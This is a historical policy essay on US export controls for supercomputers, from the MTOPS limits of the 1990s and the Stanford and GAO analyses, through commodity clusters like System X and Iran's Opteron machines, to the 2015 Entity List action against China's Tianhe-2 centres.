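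The table shows the performance limit from the first agreed figure to the last increase for the third tier. The later entries come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, and *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), a notice from BXA, now BIS.

| In force from | Limit, MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers as the US and Japan defined them |
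| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | Third tier, military and civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Third tier, civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 6,500 | Third tier, military buyers |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Third tier, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Third tier, all buyers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Third tier, all buyers |

The limit rose from 195 to 190,000, a factor of 974, in less than eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. Because the first and last figures governed different things, the third tier alone is a fairer comparison. Its civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 15 months. Its military limit started lower and doubled about every 11 months.

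The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for almost three and a half years, then rose 27-fold between July 1999 and March 2002. By mid-1999 a desktop computer with a Pentium III could do about 1,300 MTOPS, nearly seven times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer. New desktops in 2004 had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000, so under the 1996 rules the faster ones would have needed a licence for any buyer in China. Intel's new Itanium processor reportedly prompted the increase to 190,000, since a popular server with 32 Itaniums had about that rating.

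### The Stanford method

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study in 1995 to find a better basis than bargaining for setting the limit. Seymour Goodman and his two colleagues had about three months to complete the study. Goodman had helped write the 1994 paper on Russian and Western machines.

Export controls on supercomputers rested on three premises. The first was that some important military problems could not be solved properly without a fast computer. The second was that some hostile country had the scientists and the weapons industry to use the answers. The third was that the computers had features that allowed a government to control them. Controls would serve no purpose if either of the first two was false, and would not work if the third was false.

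The next step was to find the performance level below which controls could not work. This was the speed of the most powerful computer that governments and manufacturers could no longer track, or of the best machine that countries such as Russia, China and India had or could build, whichever was faster. The untrackable Western machines had recently become the faster of the two. A computer was harder to control if it was small, cheap in its basic version, easy to upgrade, and sold in large numbers through dealers. Manufacturers' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

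The Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge, large servers with many processors sharing one memory, set the floor in 1995. Several thousand Challenges were in use, and an owner could add processor boards without telling the manufacturer. In 1994 a related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18, so the main obstacle to getting a fast machine was money. Goodman and his co-authors assumed that a computer could no longer be controlled effectively about two years after its launch, when dealers had sold many and the first owners were reselling theirs. This put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

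To find the ceiling, the researchers asked American weapons designers and military users for the least powerful computer that could do their work, and looked up its rating. They called these minimum requirements "stalactites" because they hang above a floor that rises each year. Better software can also lower a requirement, which narrows the gap from above. Once the floor reaches a stalactite, export controls can no longer keep a hostile country from having the computer it needs for that job.

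Some applications needed little computing power. The design of the F-22 fighter, for example, did not need a supercomputer. Two groups of applications stood out above the floor. Research and design work started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000.

A threshold makes sense only between the floor, below which controls burden exporters without stopping buyers, and the lowest requirement above it. A threshold above that requirement releases computers that the control is supposed to withhold. In mid-1995 this gap ran from about 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS. A cautious government would choose a limit just above 5,000, and one that cared more about trade could go almost up to 7,000.

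Goodman and his co-authors expected the performance of uncontrollable computers to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. On that forecast, the first group of military uses would be out of reach of controls within about two years, and the second by the end of the decade. They therefore recommended a review at least every twelve months. They also suspected that most military uses were already possible on uncontrollable computers or soon would be.

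The ceiling was the less certain half of the calculation. The researchers had data on about 700 defence projects but could interview only a few of the teams, who always wanted faster computers and were not used to estimating the minimum they needed. The answers also described American work, and a country with different weapons and lower standards might do something dangerous with much less computing power.

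*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, published by the same researchers in April 1998, repeated the exercise and found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and impossible without a computer that governments could still control. The paper also discussed judging each computer by the highest rating its owner could upgrade it to, instead of its rating at export. That would have removed the incentive to buy a small version and add processors later.

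### What GAO found missing

GAO examined the 1996 decision for a Senate subcommittee and thought the evidence for it was weak. It found that the Stanford study contained no data or analysis to support its central claim, that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control. The study listed features that made a computer hard to control but gave no thresholds for them. It assumed that some machines would reach hostile countries and that stopping this would cost too much, but did not estimate the cost.

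GAO's second complaint was that nobody had worked out what China, Russia or India could do with the computers. The study's sponsors had asked for this analysis, but Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary information. The Defense Department did not do the analysis either. Officials had sorted countries into tiers by six criteria, including their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States. They could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers when the study put the floor at twice that.

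The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, finished a study of the question in June 1998, two and a half years after the rule. It concluded that China's nuclear programme would gain the most, especially if all nuclear testing stopped. Russia would gain less because it already had so much test data. India and Pakistan could now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had collected data from their nuclear tests that May.

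The Stanford method was a poor fit for India and Pakistan. The range of computing performance useful to them lay entirely below the Stanford floor, so no threshold could be both enforceable and low enough to matter. The gap of 1995 existed for a country that wanted to do the same work as the United States, but the countries that worried Washington had other goals.

GAO also disputed that fast computers were available everywhere, applying the foreign availability test in US export law. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. Two of the three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing to the third tier, while a German company had made a few sales. American officials put China's own machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and doubted that Russia had ever built a faster one. GAO concluded that third-tier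 countries could not easily get computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS from abroad without restrictions.

Commerce replied that foreign availability was a Cold War idea that made little sense in a global market. GAO was asking whether other countries would sell such computers, while the Stanford researchers were asking whether Americans could keep track of their own. If every fast computer were American but dealers sold them by the thousand, GAO would call them controllable and the Stanford researchers would not.

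The Stanford question is more useful for American export policy, but GAO was right that nobody had supplied the evidence to answer it. When GAO asked government agencies for cases of hostile countries secretly upgrading American machines, they had none. Their lack of cases does not prove much, since embassy staff had checked only 20 exported computers in three years.

### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

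There was evidence that computers were getting past the controls before GAO reported. In October 1996 it emerged that the administration was considering an application from Hewlett-Packard to sell a supercomputer to Minatom, the Russian ministry in charge of nuclear weapons. The administration turned it down, along with a similar request from IBM. Russia said that it needed the computers to keep its existing warheads safe and reliable now that a treaty banned nuclear tests, but American critics feared that it would use them to design new ones.

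In February 1997, the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that Minatom had American supercomputers anyway. They came from Silicon Graphics and were meant for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything Russia had had before. Press reports put them at about 4,500 MTOPS, and GAO calculated that joining them could give 9,000 or perhaps 14,000 MTOPS.

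Silicon Graphics said its customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, had described the work as environmental science. The company's head, Edward McCracken, admitted "serious judgmental errors" in not knowing that this was another name for the weapons laboratory. A directory of Russian defence companies, which the Commerce Department had published for exporters in 1995, listed the institute as a nuclear weapons facility, and the institute's website mentioned nuclear explosives.

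At 4,500 MTOPS, the computers were above the limit for military buyers and below the limit for civilians, so the seller had to judge which kind of buyer it had to know whether the sale needed a licence. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, called this a "dishonor system" in which an exporter earned money by closing its eyes. The Justice Department was still investigating Silicon Graphics in January 1998.

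IBM computers also reached Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16, while GAO refers to 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 counts in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count. Washington first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiations Russia agreed to move them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre in the same town, which opened in October 1999.

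These sales support both sides of the argument. The computers ran at speeds that the Stanford researchers had called uncontrollable, and U.S. officials apparently learned of the Silicon Graphics sale from the buyer's boasting. But a few minutes with a government directory would have identified the customer, and when Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied to sell to Minatom, officials turned them down. The weak point in these cases was customer screening, which the 1996 rules had shifted to companies that had a reason not to check carefully.

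### Chinese purchases and the Cox committee

China was buying more of these computers than Russia. A Commerce official told Congress in April 1997 that there were 47 American supercomputers in China. GAO counted 77 exports of 2,000 MTOPS or more between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Reports in June 1997 put the number in the hundreds, because Chinese buyers were said to be ordering machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and adding boards to push them over the limit. The Pentium II example shows that a small change is enough to do this. If the reports were right, official counts missed these machines, since they included only exports of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

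Civilian and military buyers were especially hard to tell apart in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the armed forces. One Sun Microsystems computer went without a licence through a Hong Kong distributor to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre of the Chinese army. It was back in the United States by the end of November 1997. Until June 1998, China refused to let American officials visit exported computers, so Washington had no way to confirm what most buyers were doing with them.

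In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had passed rocket technology to China. The committee also looked into computers, and the public version of its report came out in May 1999. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee found that Chinese buyers had got around the controls, that some were joining slower computers together to get more speed, and that American companies generally did not know what their customers used the machines for. The committee also alleged that China had used the looser rules of 1996 to advance its nuclear weapons programme.

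That last allegation is the hardest to assess. China had a strong motive, and the Energy Department had named it as the country with the most to gain. But the lack of inspections, which worried the committee, also left little direct evidence of what any particular computer was doing. The committee wanted open inspections, and lower limits for China if it refused them. It also wanted a yearly threat assessment and tests of how well exported computers could work together. The Clinton administration agreed that visits were needed but said that no country would allow them without notice and that inspecting every site would be wasteful.

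### Notification and checks after shipment

After the revelations about Russia and China, Congress tightened the rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for the 1998 fiscal year, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. McLoughlin and Fergusson present the law as partly a response to the Cox committee, but the committee did not yet exist. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier. Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the arms control agency had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. This returned the judgement about buyers to officials, who had access to intelligence that a sales department did not.

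The act also required Commerce to check on every such computer after delivery. An inspector could confirm that the machine was where the seller had said it would be, which made it harder to move one to a weapons laboratory. But laboratory experts told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was being used for. Finding out would have required specialists to examine its internal records, and inspectors had no training in computers, so they would not have detected weapons calculations run on a machine that stayed in a university.

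Inspecting every machine also became unmanageable as ordinary computers exceeded the threshold. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

The most controversial provision required the President to give Congress six months' notice before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level and four months' notice before moving a country out of the third tier. The administration announced higher limits in July 1999. The civilian limit rose immediately, but the notice requirement delayed the new military limit until February 2000. By then Intel was about to release chips of more than 5,000 MTOPS, and a machine with two of them would exceed the new military limit of 6,500. In October 2000 Congress shortened the notice for raising the level to 60 days.

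### Industry and the advocates of nonproliferation

Manufacturers argued that the controls cost them sales without preventing anyone from getting computers. A Sun Microsystems executive said its products had an average life of 18 months, so a long licence review could take up much of a model's time on the market. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, estimated in 1994 that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining controls. The industry's favourite example was Cray's lost sale to India, which went on to sell a supercomputer of its own.

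Nonproliferation advocates thought India was a poor example. They argued that the years of delay had held back Indian nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build a computer if it could have bought one elsewhere. They also thought the United States had a duty under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to refuse such sales whatever its competitors did, and that others would eventually follow. Their precedent was a 1978 law that required international safeguards on American nuclear exports. European and Russian suppliers took 12 years to adopt the same policy.

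The precedent is weak because a reactor design, unlike a computer, is still useful after 12 years. But the industry's losses were probably smaller than it claimed. Only 220 of the 3,967 fast computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997, about 5.5 per cent, went to the third tier, and GAO found few foreign competitors ready to take those sales. Manufacturers stood to lose mostly future growth, since third-tier sales had risen from one machine in the 1994 fiscal year to 171 in 1997.

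By 1999 political opinion had shifted in the industry's favour. After months of lobbying, the Republican leader of the Senate and Cox himself were among those who called for looser limits, weeks after Cox's report came out. The Pentagon accepted the increase of July 1999 but insisted on keeping separate limits for civilian and military buyers, and it refused to let the limits rise automatically with the speed of new computers. The separate limits ended in October 2000. Officials had found it hard to tell the two kinds of buyer apart. With the limit at 28,000 MTOPS, weapons laboratories no longer had a special limit, although a separate rule still let the government block the sale of a computer of any speed to a weapons programme.

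In January 2001, as he left office, Clinton said he favoured ending the controls altogether because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them. The act of 1997 prevented this, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing its provisions on computers. The limits kept rising anyway, and in December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Slower computers could go to any country not under an embargo or sanctions.

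## Clusters built from uncontrolled computers

The limit of 190,000 MTOPS applied to each computer separately. A buyer in China or India could order a few hundred smaller computers, none of which needed a licence, and network them into a cluster. Researchers in the United States had been building such clusters since 1994 because they could not afford supercomputers.

In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, connected 16 PCs with Intel 486 processors and named the machine Beowulf. The PCs ran Linux, a free operating system, and exchanged data over Ethernet, the usual office network. One Ethernet was too slow for 16 processors, so Becker rewrote the network software to spread the traffic over two or more. Other laboratories copied the idea and the name. In 2000 GAO published photographs of a Beowulf at Clemson University in South Carolina and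 a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India.

### How a cluster divides the work

Code-breaking barely uses a cluster's network, but a simulation of the weather or an explosion has to exchange data between computers after every step, which slows it down.

Suppose a program divides a cube of air into a billion cells, 1,000 along each edge, and 1,000 computers share them. Each computer takes a block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, or a million. If every cell needs 1,000 operations per step and each computer does a billion operations a second, the arithmetic takes one second. The computers then have to swap the values along the six faces of their blocks, which hold 60,000 cells. At ten numbers per cell and eight bytes per number, each computer sends 4.8 megabytes. The Ethernet common around 2000 carried 12.5 megabytes a second, so the exchange takes about 0.4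 seconds, and the computers spend more than a quarter of their time waiting. A network that carries a gigabyte a second cuts the exchange to about 0.005 seconds.

Adding computers increases the share of time spent waiting for data. With 8,000 computers, each block has 50 cells along an edge. The arithmetic per block falls to an eighth, but the data on its faces falls only to a quarter, because a block's volume shrinks faster than its surface. On the slow network, eight times as many computers run the program about six times as fast, and 64 times as many run it only 35 times as fast. On the fast network, the speedups are close to 8 and 64.

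This leaves out the delay before a message arrives, which matters when messages are short and frequent. Around 2000, a message took roughly a tenth of a millisecond to get through ordinary Ethernet and its software, long enough for a processor doing a billion operations a second to do 100,000. In some programs, each computer also needs much more than its neighbours' data. Many weather models describe the atmosphere as a sum of waves, and the computers must all exchange data with one another to calculate a wave that circles the globe.

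A government that wanted to run forecasts or warhead simulations on a cluster needed cheap PCs, a good network, and a program written or rewritten for the cluster.

### System X

In 2003 Virginia Tech, a state university, bought 1,100 Power Mac G5s, desktop computers that Apple sold to the public, and joined them into a cluster called System X. Each Mac had two processors, and each processor ran at two billion cycles a second and could complete four 64-bit floating-point operations per cycle. The peak speed was therefore 16 gigaflops per computer and 17.6 teraflops for the cluster.

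System X reached 10.28 teraflops, or 58 per cent of its peak, on Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking. The Register (2003) reported that only Japan's Earth Simulator (35.9 teraflops) and ASCI Q (13.8 teraflops), at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, were faster. System X had 2,200 processors, compared with ASCI Q's 8,160.

Virginia Tech's staff assembled the cluster in three months for $5.2 million, according to GCN (2004). The Vindicator's *Super bargain* gives the cost as about $7 million and adds that students put the computers on metal racks in return for football tickets and pizza. R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003) carried a claim from an announcement by Mellanox, which sold networking equipment, that comparable systems cost more than ten times as much on average. Even at $7 million, the cluster cost less than $700,000 per measured teraflops.

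System X connected ordinary computers with Mellanox's InfiniBand equipment, which anyone with the money could buy. InfiniBand was a specialized type of network designed for joining servers, and a link of that generation carried about a gigabyte a second in each direction.

Clusters also do better on Linpack than on most other work. Doubling the number of equations quadruples the data but multiplies the arithmetic by eight, so the network matters less as the problem grows, and owners choose the size that gives them the best score. Virginia Tech's result was a fair measure of how much arithmetic speed money could buy, but a much poorer guide to how System X would have run a weather model.

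The desktop Macs' memory also could not correct its own errors, so an occasional wrong bit was likely in a calculation that ran on 1,100 computers for days. In 2004 the university replaced all of them with Apple's rack-mounted servers, which had better memory and slightly faster processors. The Mac Observer's *Virginia Tech Xserve G5 Cluster Hits 12.25 Teraflops* put the extra cost at about $600,000, including 50 additional computers.

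No export rule at the time would have restricted the Macs. Even the fastest new desktops were far below the limit, so a company could sell thousands of them in China.

### GAO's finding of December 2000

Three years before System X, GAO told the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the controls were ineffective. The Commerce Department rated each computer individually and required a licence to export those above 28,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. Its technical advisers had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had confirmed this in February 2000. Livermore's analysts thought that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

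The Clinton administration mentioned clusters in the reports it sent to Congress that year to justify higher limits, but it set the limits by the speed of single machines. Manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, and the administration chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. GAO also complained that the August report covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that the Stanford researchers had found on computers up to that level.

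Livermore estimated that a cluster of commercial parts performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that joining the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their price. The software was widely available, and universities around the world taught students to write programs for it. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that people in China and India already had the expertise to build clusters. Running a cluster was harder, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data between disks and archives by hand. American laboratories paid vendors to do this, but Livermore thought it would be less of a problem for India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. One Indian facility on the Entity List was already advertising clusters of workstations joined by commercial networks.

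Commerce's advisers had examined three alternatives to MTOPS. The simplest was to count processors. Commerce could, for example, require a licence for any computer with eight or more, and it would not have to raise the limit whenever chips got faster. But specialists disagreed on what counted as one processor, and a single unusual chip could outperform several ordinary ones.

The advisers also considered power dissipation. Japan already judged the environmental effects of computers by the ratio of watts to MTOPS, adjusted for the size of the box. The advisers soon dropped the idea because two equally fast computers could get different scores if they had different boxes, power supplies or disk drives.

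Linpack looked more promising, at least for machines above about 100,000 MTOPS. But a computer's Linpack score changes with the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the customer will install. Industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a benchmark, and warned that designers would find ways around whichever one the government chose.

None of these would have dealt with clusters, because each still rated the computer that the exporter shipped. A buyer could order computers with four processors each, or with modest Linpack scores, and connect them after delivery. GAO found the same flaw in the idea of rating every computer by the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to.

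Controls on networking equipment would have addressed clustering more directly. But the officials and manufacturers whom GAO consulted said that fast networking equipment was made all over the world and was already too cheap and common to restrict. They made an exception for some high-end equipment, which was proprietary and which customers could not easily run without the vendor's help.

GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts. Commerce and the Defense Department agreed with most of GAO's findings but rejected the panel, saying they were already studying the matter. Neither department produced evidence of these studies when GAO asked for it. In January 2001 the limit for China and Russia rose to 85,000 MTOPS, above the performance of any cluster the advisers had seen, which ended the inconsistency for the time being.

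### Weapons programs on linked processors

A high rating for a cluster does not prove that a weapons designer can use it, as Christopher Cox's U.S. House Select Committee pointed out in 1999. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the committee's report, acknowledged that cheap linked processors could reach the speed of a supercomputer. It added that nobody had yet shown how much time and money it would take to adapt significant defence programs to such systems and run them effectively. Efficiency depended on the program, the programmer's skill and the software that connected the machines.

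China could get enough processors for a powerful cluster but lacked the rest of the system. The U.S. House Select Committee estimated that a complete three-dimensional model of a nuclear warhead needed a computer rated at a million MTOPS or more, a hundred times the rating of the fastest American computers that China had imported. About 8,000 Pentium IIs with fast enough links would have had that rating under the old formula, which counted each processor beyond the 256th at no more than 30 per cent. China acquired about 4.5 million PCs, servers and workstations in 1998 alone, and Chinese companies made some 60 per cent of them. But the committee found that China's software lagged further behind the world than its hardware did.

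American weapons laboratories soon answered part of the question by using linked processors themselves. The committee had noted that they were already studying linked systems for modelling the warhead stockpile. Los Alamos did this work on ASCI Q, which consisted of thousands of linked processors and ranked just ahead of System X in 2003. Another weapons laboratory, Sandia, built Red Storm with AMD's Opteron, a processor that companies also bought for ordinary servers. After an upgrade, Red Storm had more than 26,000 Opteron cores, according to Sandia Lab News.

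Sandia, however, wrote its own specifications rather than connecting servers from a catalogue. Cray built the hardware to meet them, and Sandia developed much of the software. Each processor ran a stripped-down operating system that did little more than load a job, put it on the network and stop it. An ordinary operating system occasionally interrupts its processor for housekeeping. The delay is unnoticeable on one computer, but when thousands of processors must finish a step together, they all wait for any that has been interrupted.

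The committee was right about the clusters of 1999, but the problem was not permanent. Demanding weapons programs later ran well on mass-market processors, after a laboratory with a large budget and long experience had designed the network and software around them. It is less clear whether a foreign laboratory could have done the same with off-the-shelf parts. GAO cited no case of one that had, but Goodman had already told it that the government was not collecting that kind of information.

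### Adjusted peak performance

The United States stopped rating whole computers in MTOPS in April 2006. The Defense and Energy Departments had reviewed the controls in 2004, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave several reasons for the change, including that the old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers. PC chips had become good at this arithmetic in order to handle video and sound, so counting it could double their apparent ability to do scientific work. The formula also rated cheap mass-market processors as equal to vector processors.

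A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, typically 64 or more, while its memory supplies the next row. Cray's classic supercomputers worked this way, and so did the Earth Simulator. On programs that need a lot of data from memory, such a processor gets much closer to its peak than an ordinary one. The new measure, adjusted peak performance or APP, takes account of this with a weight:

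APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is the peak speed of each processor in 64-bit additions and multiplications, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A computer above 0.75 WT needed a licence for export to countries such as China and Russia. A machine without vector processors reached that limit at a peak of 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine reached it at 0.83 teraflops.

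The bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation, based on how the two kinds of machine compared over a range of programs. System X and the Earth Simulator provide a check on it, since their processors had the same peak of eight gigaflops. On Linpack, the Japanese processors averaged 7.0 gigaflops each and Apple's 4.7, a ratio of about 1.5. The weights assume a ratio of 3. That is reasonable if most military programs demand more of memory than Linpack does, but it is an average, and the ratio for a particular program could be well above or below it.

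System X also shows how the new rule treated clusters. Each Mac had a peak of 16 gigaflops, or 0.016 teraflops, which was multiplied by 0.3 to give 0.0048 WT. The 0.3 factor applied because the G5 was not a vector processor under the bureau's definition, which required registers that held at least 64 numbers of 64 bits. Apple advertised a "vector" unit in the G5, but it handled only four 32-bit numbers at a time. All 1,100 computers together had a rating of about 5.3 WT, seven times the limit. A group of 156 would have stayed just below it.

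An exporter shipping 1,100 Macs would normally not have added their performance together. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies not to calculate a combined APP for processors joined by local networks, shared input and output devices or software. Companies had to combine processors only if the processors shared memory or worked at the same time through specially designed hardware. The Macs therefore counted as separate computers, each with less than a hundredth of the permitted performance.

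InfiniBand falls between an office network and specially designed hardware, and the bureau did not mention it by name. The bureau controlled equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes a second, but it exempted network controllers, and one InfiniBand link from 2003 ran slightly below that speed. Red Storm is an easier case because Cray built its network specifically for that machine, so every processor would have counted.

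The bureau was open about giving up control of the clusters. It said it had set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of commercial parts already appeared on the TOP500 list, and that it wanted to keep control of expensive machines built to order. A Defense Department official had suggested a similar approach to GAO in 2000. He wanted to control computers by how fast their processors could read from memory, which would separate the vector machines of Cray, NEC and Fujitsu from other computers. Industry experts put the market for such machines at about 300 a year, which made them about as easy to monitor as the Crays of the 1980s. The weights of 0.9 and 0.3 made the same distinction more crudely, but exporters could apply them without revealing trade secrets about their designs.

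By then, few exports of fast computers still needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to cut licence applications for them by about 90 per cent, or six fewer over the next six months, which implies that exporters had been filing about one a month. In the 1995 fiscal year they had filed 459.

### Iran's cluster of 2007

The performance limit hardly mattered for Iran, because the United States banned almost all exports to the country. BIS controlled exports to Iran of computers rated at 0.00001 WT or more, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 from the 1980s. Iran was therefore a test of whether a government could stop a buyer from getting even ordinary parts.

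In December 2007 reporters noticed that a research centre at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran claimed on its website to have built a supercomputer from AMD's Opteron processors. The machine had 216 cores, ran Linux and had a speed of 860 gigaflops, according to IT World Canada's *Iranian HPC centre pulls Opteron photos from site*. The centre said the machine was for weather forecasting. Its APP was about 0.26 WT, low enough that China could have bought the whole machine without a licence, but a single core had about 120 times the APP allowed for Iran.

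The centre had also posted photographs of its staff at work, with a stack of boxes in the background marked by hand with "Thacker" and "U.A.E." Thacker FZE, in the United Arab Emirates, was an authorised distributor of AMD's products. The photographs disappeared after the first reports. AMD said that it had never authorised any shipment to Iran. A spokesman for the distributor said that it had no customers there, but that individual Iranians bought "one or two pieces" in places such as the Emirates and carried them home. That is possible, since 216 cores require only 108 dual-core chips, which would fit in a suitcase.

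American officials never publicly established how the chips reached Tehran. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked AMD about the report in May 2009. It closed its review five days after AMD replied and had no further comments (Blye, 2009).

Supermicro, an American server maker, had already settled charges in 2006 over six shipments that went to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department was considering stricter licensing for a special category of countries through which goods were being diverted. Dubai's chamber of commerce replied that its members, who imported nearly $12 billion of American goods, would probably buy elsewhere.

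A weather computer was not very alarming, and Export Law Blog (2007) pointed out that the world's fastest machine was more than 500 times faster than this one. But other customers could get the same parts. In 2009 Computerworld reported that Iran's Aerospace Research Institute had listed an Opteron cluster on its website. The cluster had grown from 32 cores to 96 and had a speed of 192 gigaflops. The institute designed research rockets. Valerie Lincy, who edited the Wisconsin Project's website on Iran and had found the page, said the institute's work on motors and stage separation applied directly to ballistic missiles. Iranian dealers were openly advertising American servers and network equipment.

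The rocket institute's cluster ran at 192 gigaflops, which was slow for its day but nearly 2,000 times faster than the 100 megaflops at which American agencies had begun to control supercomputers in the 1980s. The difficulty of rocket design had not grown in proportion. Perhaps the embargo had kept Iran's computers far behind those of other countries, but still fast enough to matter for missile work.

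It is uncertain how much of Iran's lag the embargo caused. The Tehran cluster came four years after System X and had about a twentieth of its peak performance. HPCwire (2021) attributes Iran's slow progress in supercomputing to decades of sanctions, and Data Center Dynamics reports that Iran had to buy through middlemen and shell companies. Amirkabir's earlier machines were small too, beginning with a cluster of 32 PCs in 2001. Buying through middlemen probably raises the price of each processor and makes it hard to order thousands at once. A fast network with a manufacturer's support would be even harder to get. But nobody has published what Iran paid, and the university may have had a small budget.

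### Lewis's reading of the MTOPS years

James Lewis, a specialist in technology policy, lists the 1990s limits on fast computers among several export controls that he thinks backfired. He makes this argument in *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over selling China the H200, an AI accelerator made by Nvidia. Lewis recalls a well-known 1999 Apple commercial in which tanks surround a Mac that is supposedly too powerful to export. In 2003, Virginia Tech bought 1,100 of that Mac's successors.

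He says buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining chips that were below the threshold, and officials had to keep changing the rules because chips improved so quickly. He also says the controls encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he now ranks third in the world by production. He expects the controls on AI chips to have the same result.

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, which supports his point about changing the rules. The record also supports his point about combining chips, but he leaves out that clusters could match a controlled machine's rating long before they could match its performance on difficult programs. Sandia needed a custom network to close that gap. The cheap parts were also consumer goods that companies sold by the million in every country. A chip that only a few firms can make, for a few thousand large customers, may be harder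 to collect.

Lewis concedes that export controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but he thinks the effect is too small to justify the harm to American companies. Iran's clusters are some evidence for both points, since they were small and late but apparently good enough for a rocket institute.

His claim about China's chip industry has the least support from these years. In 1999 the Cox committee found that American computers dominated the Chinese market and that China had practically no supercomputer industry of its own. The few fast machines China had assembled ran on American chips. After that, Washington kept raising the limits, so Chinese engineers had little reason to replace processors they could buy freely. They got a much stronger reason in 2015, when the United States refused to let Intel supply China's largest supercomputer centres.

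## China's supercomputers after the 2015 refusal of Intel processors

In 2015 the fastest computer on the TOP500 list was China's Tianhe-2, which used American processors. It had held first place since June 2013, according to Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015), and had a peak of 54 petaflops. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, developed it for the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* called it the world's largest assembly of Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators. The article also claimed that Intel had given a discount of nearly 70 per cent, which some Intel employees disputed. Tianhe-2 was due to double in size during 2015, reaching a peak of 110 petaflops with more of the same Intel parts.

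### The refusal

Intel told American officials about the upgrade, according to MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*. In August 2014 the Commerce Department replied that Intel needed a licence to send Xeon and Xeon Phi parts to the Chinese company Inspur for certain supercomputer projects. The department rejected Intel's application, according to a company statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015).

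On 18 February 2015 the United States put NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A, and the government believed that both served "nuclear explosive activities", a phrase that covers the design, development and manufacture of nuclear weapons. The notice gave no evidence. The accusation was plausible, since China had data from its own nuclear tests and a military university had built the machines. But Tianhe-2 stood on the campus of Sun Yat-sen University, and nobody outside could check which programs it ran.

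The four Chinese institutions now needed a licence for all items covered by American export rules, even ordinary ones. The bureau promised to review their applications case by case, so approval remained possible, at least on paper. The Pakistani and Emirati parties in the same notice faced a presumption of denial.

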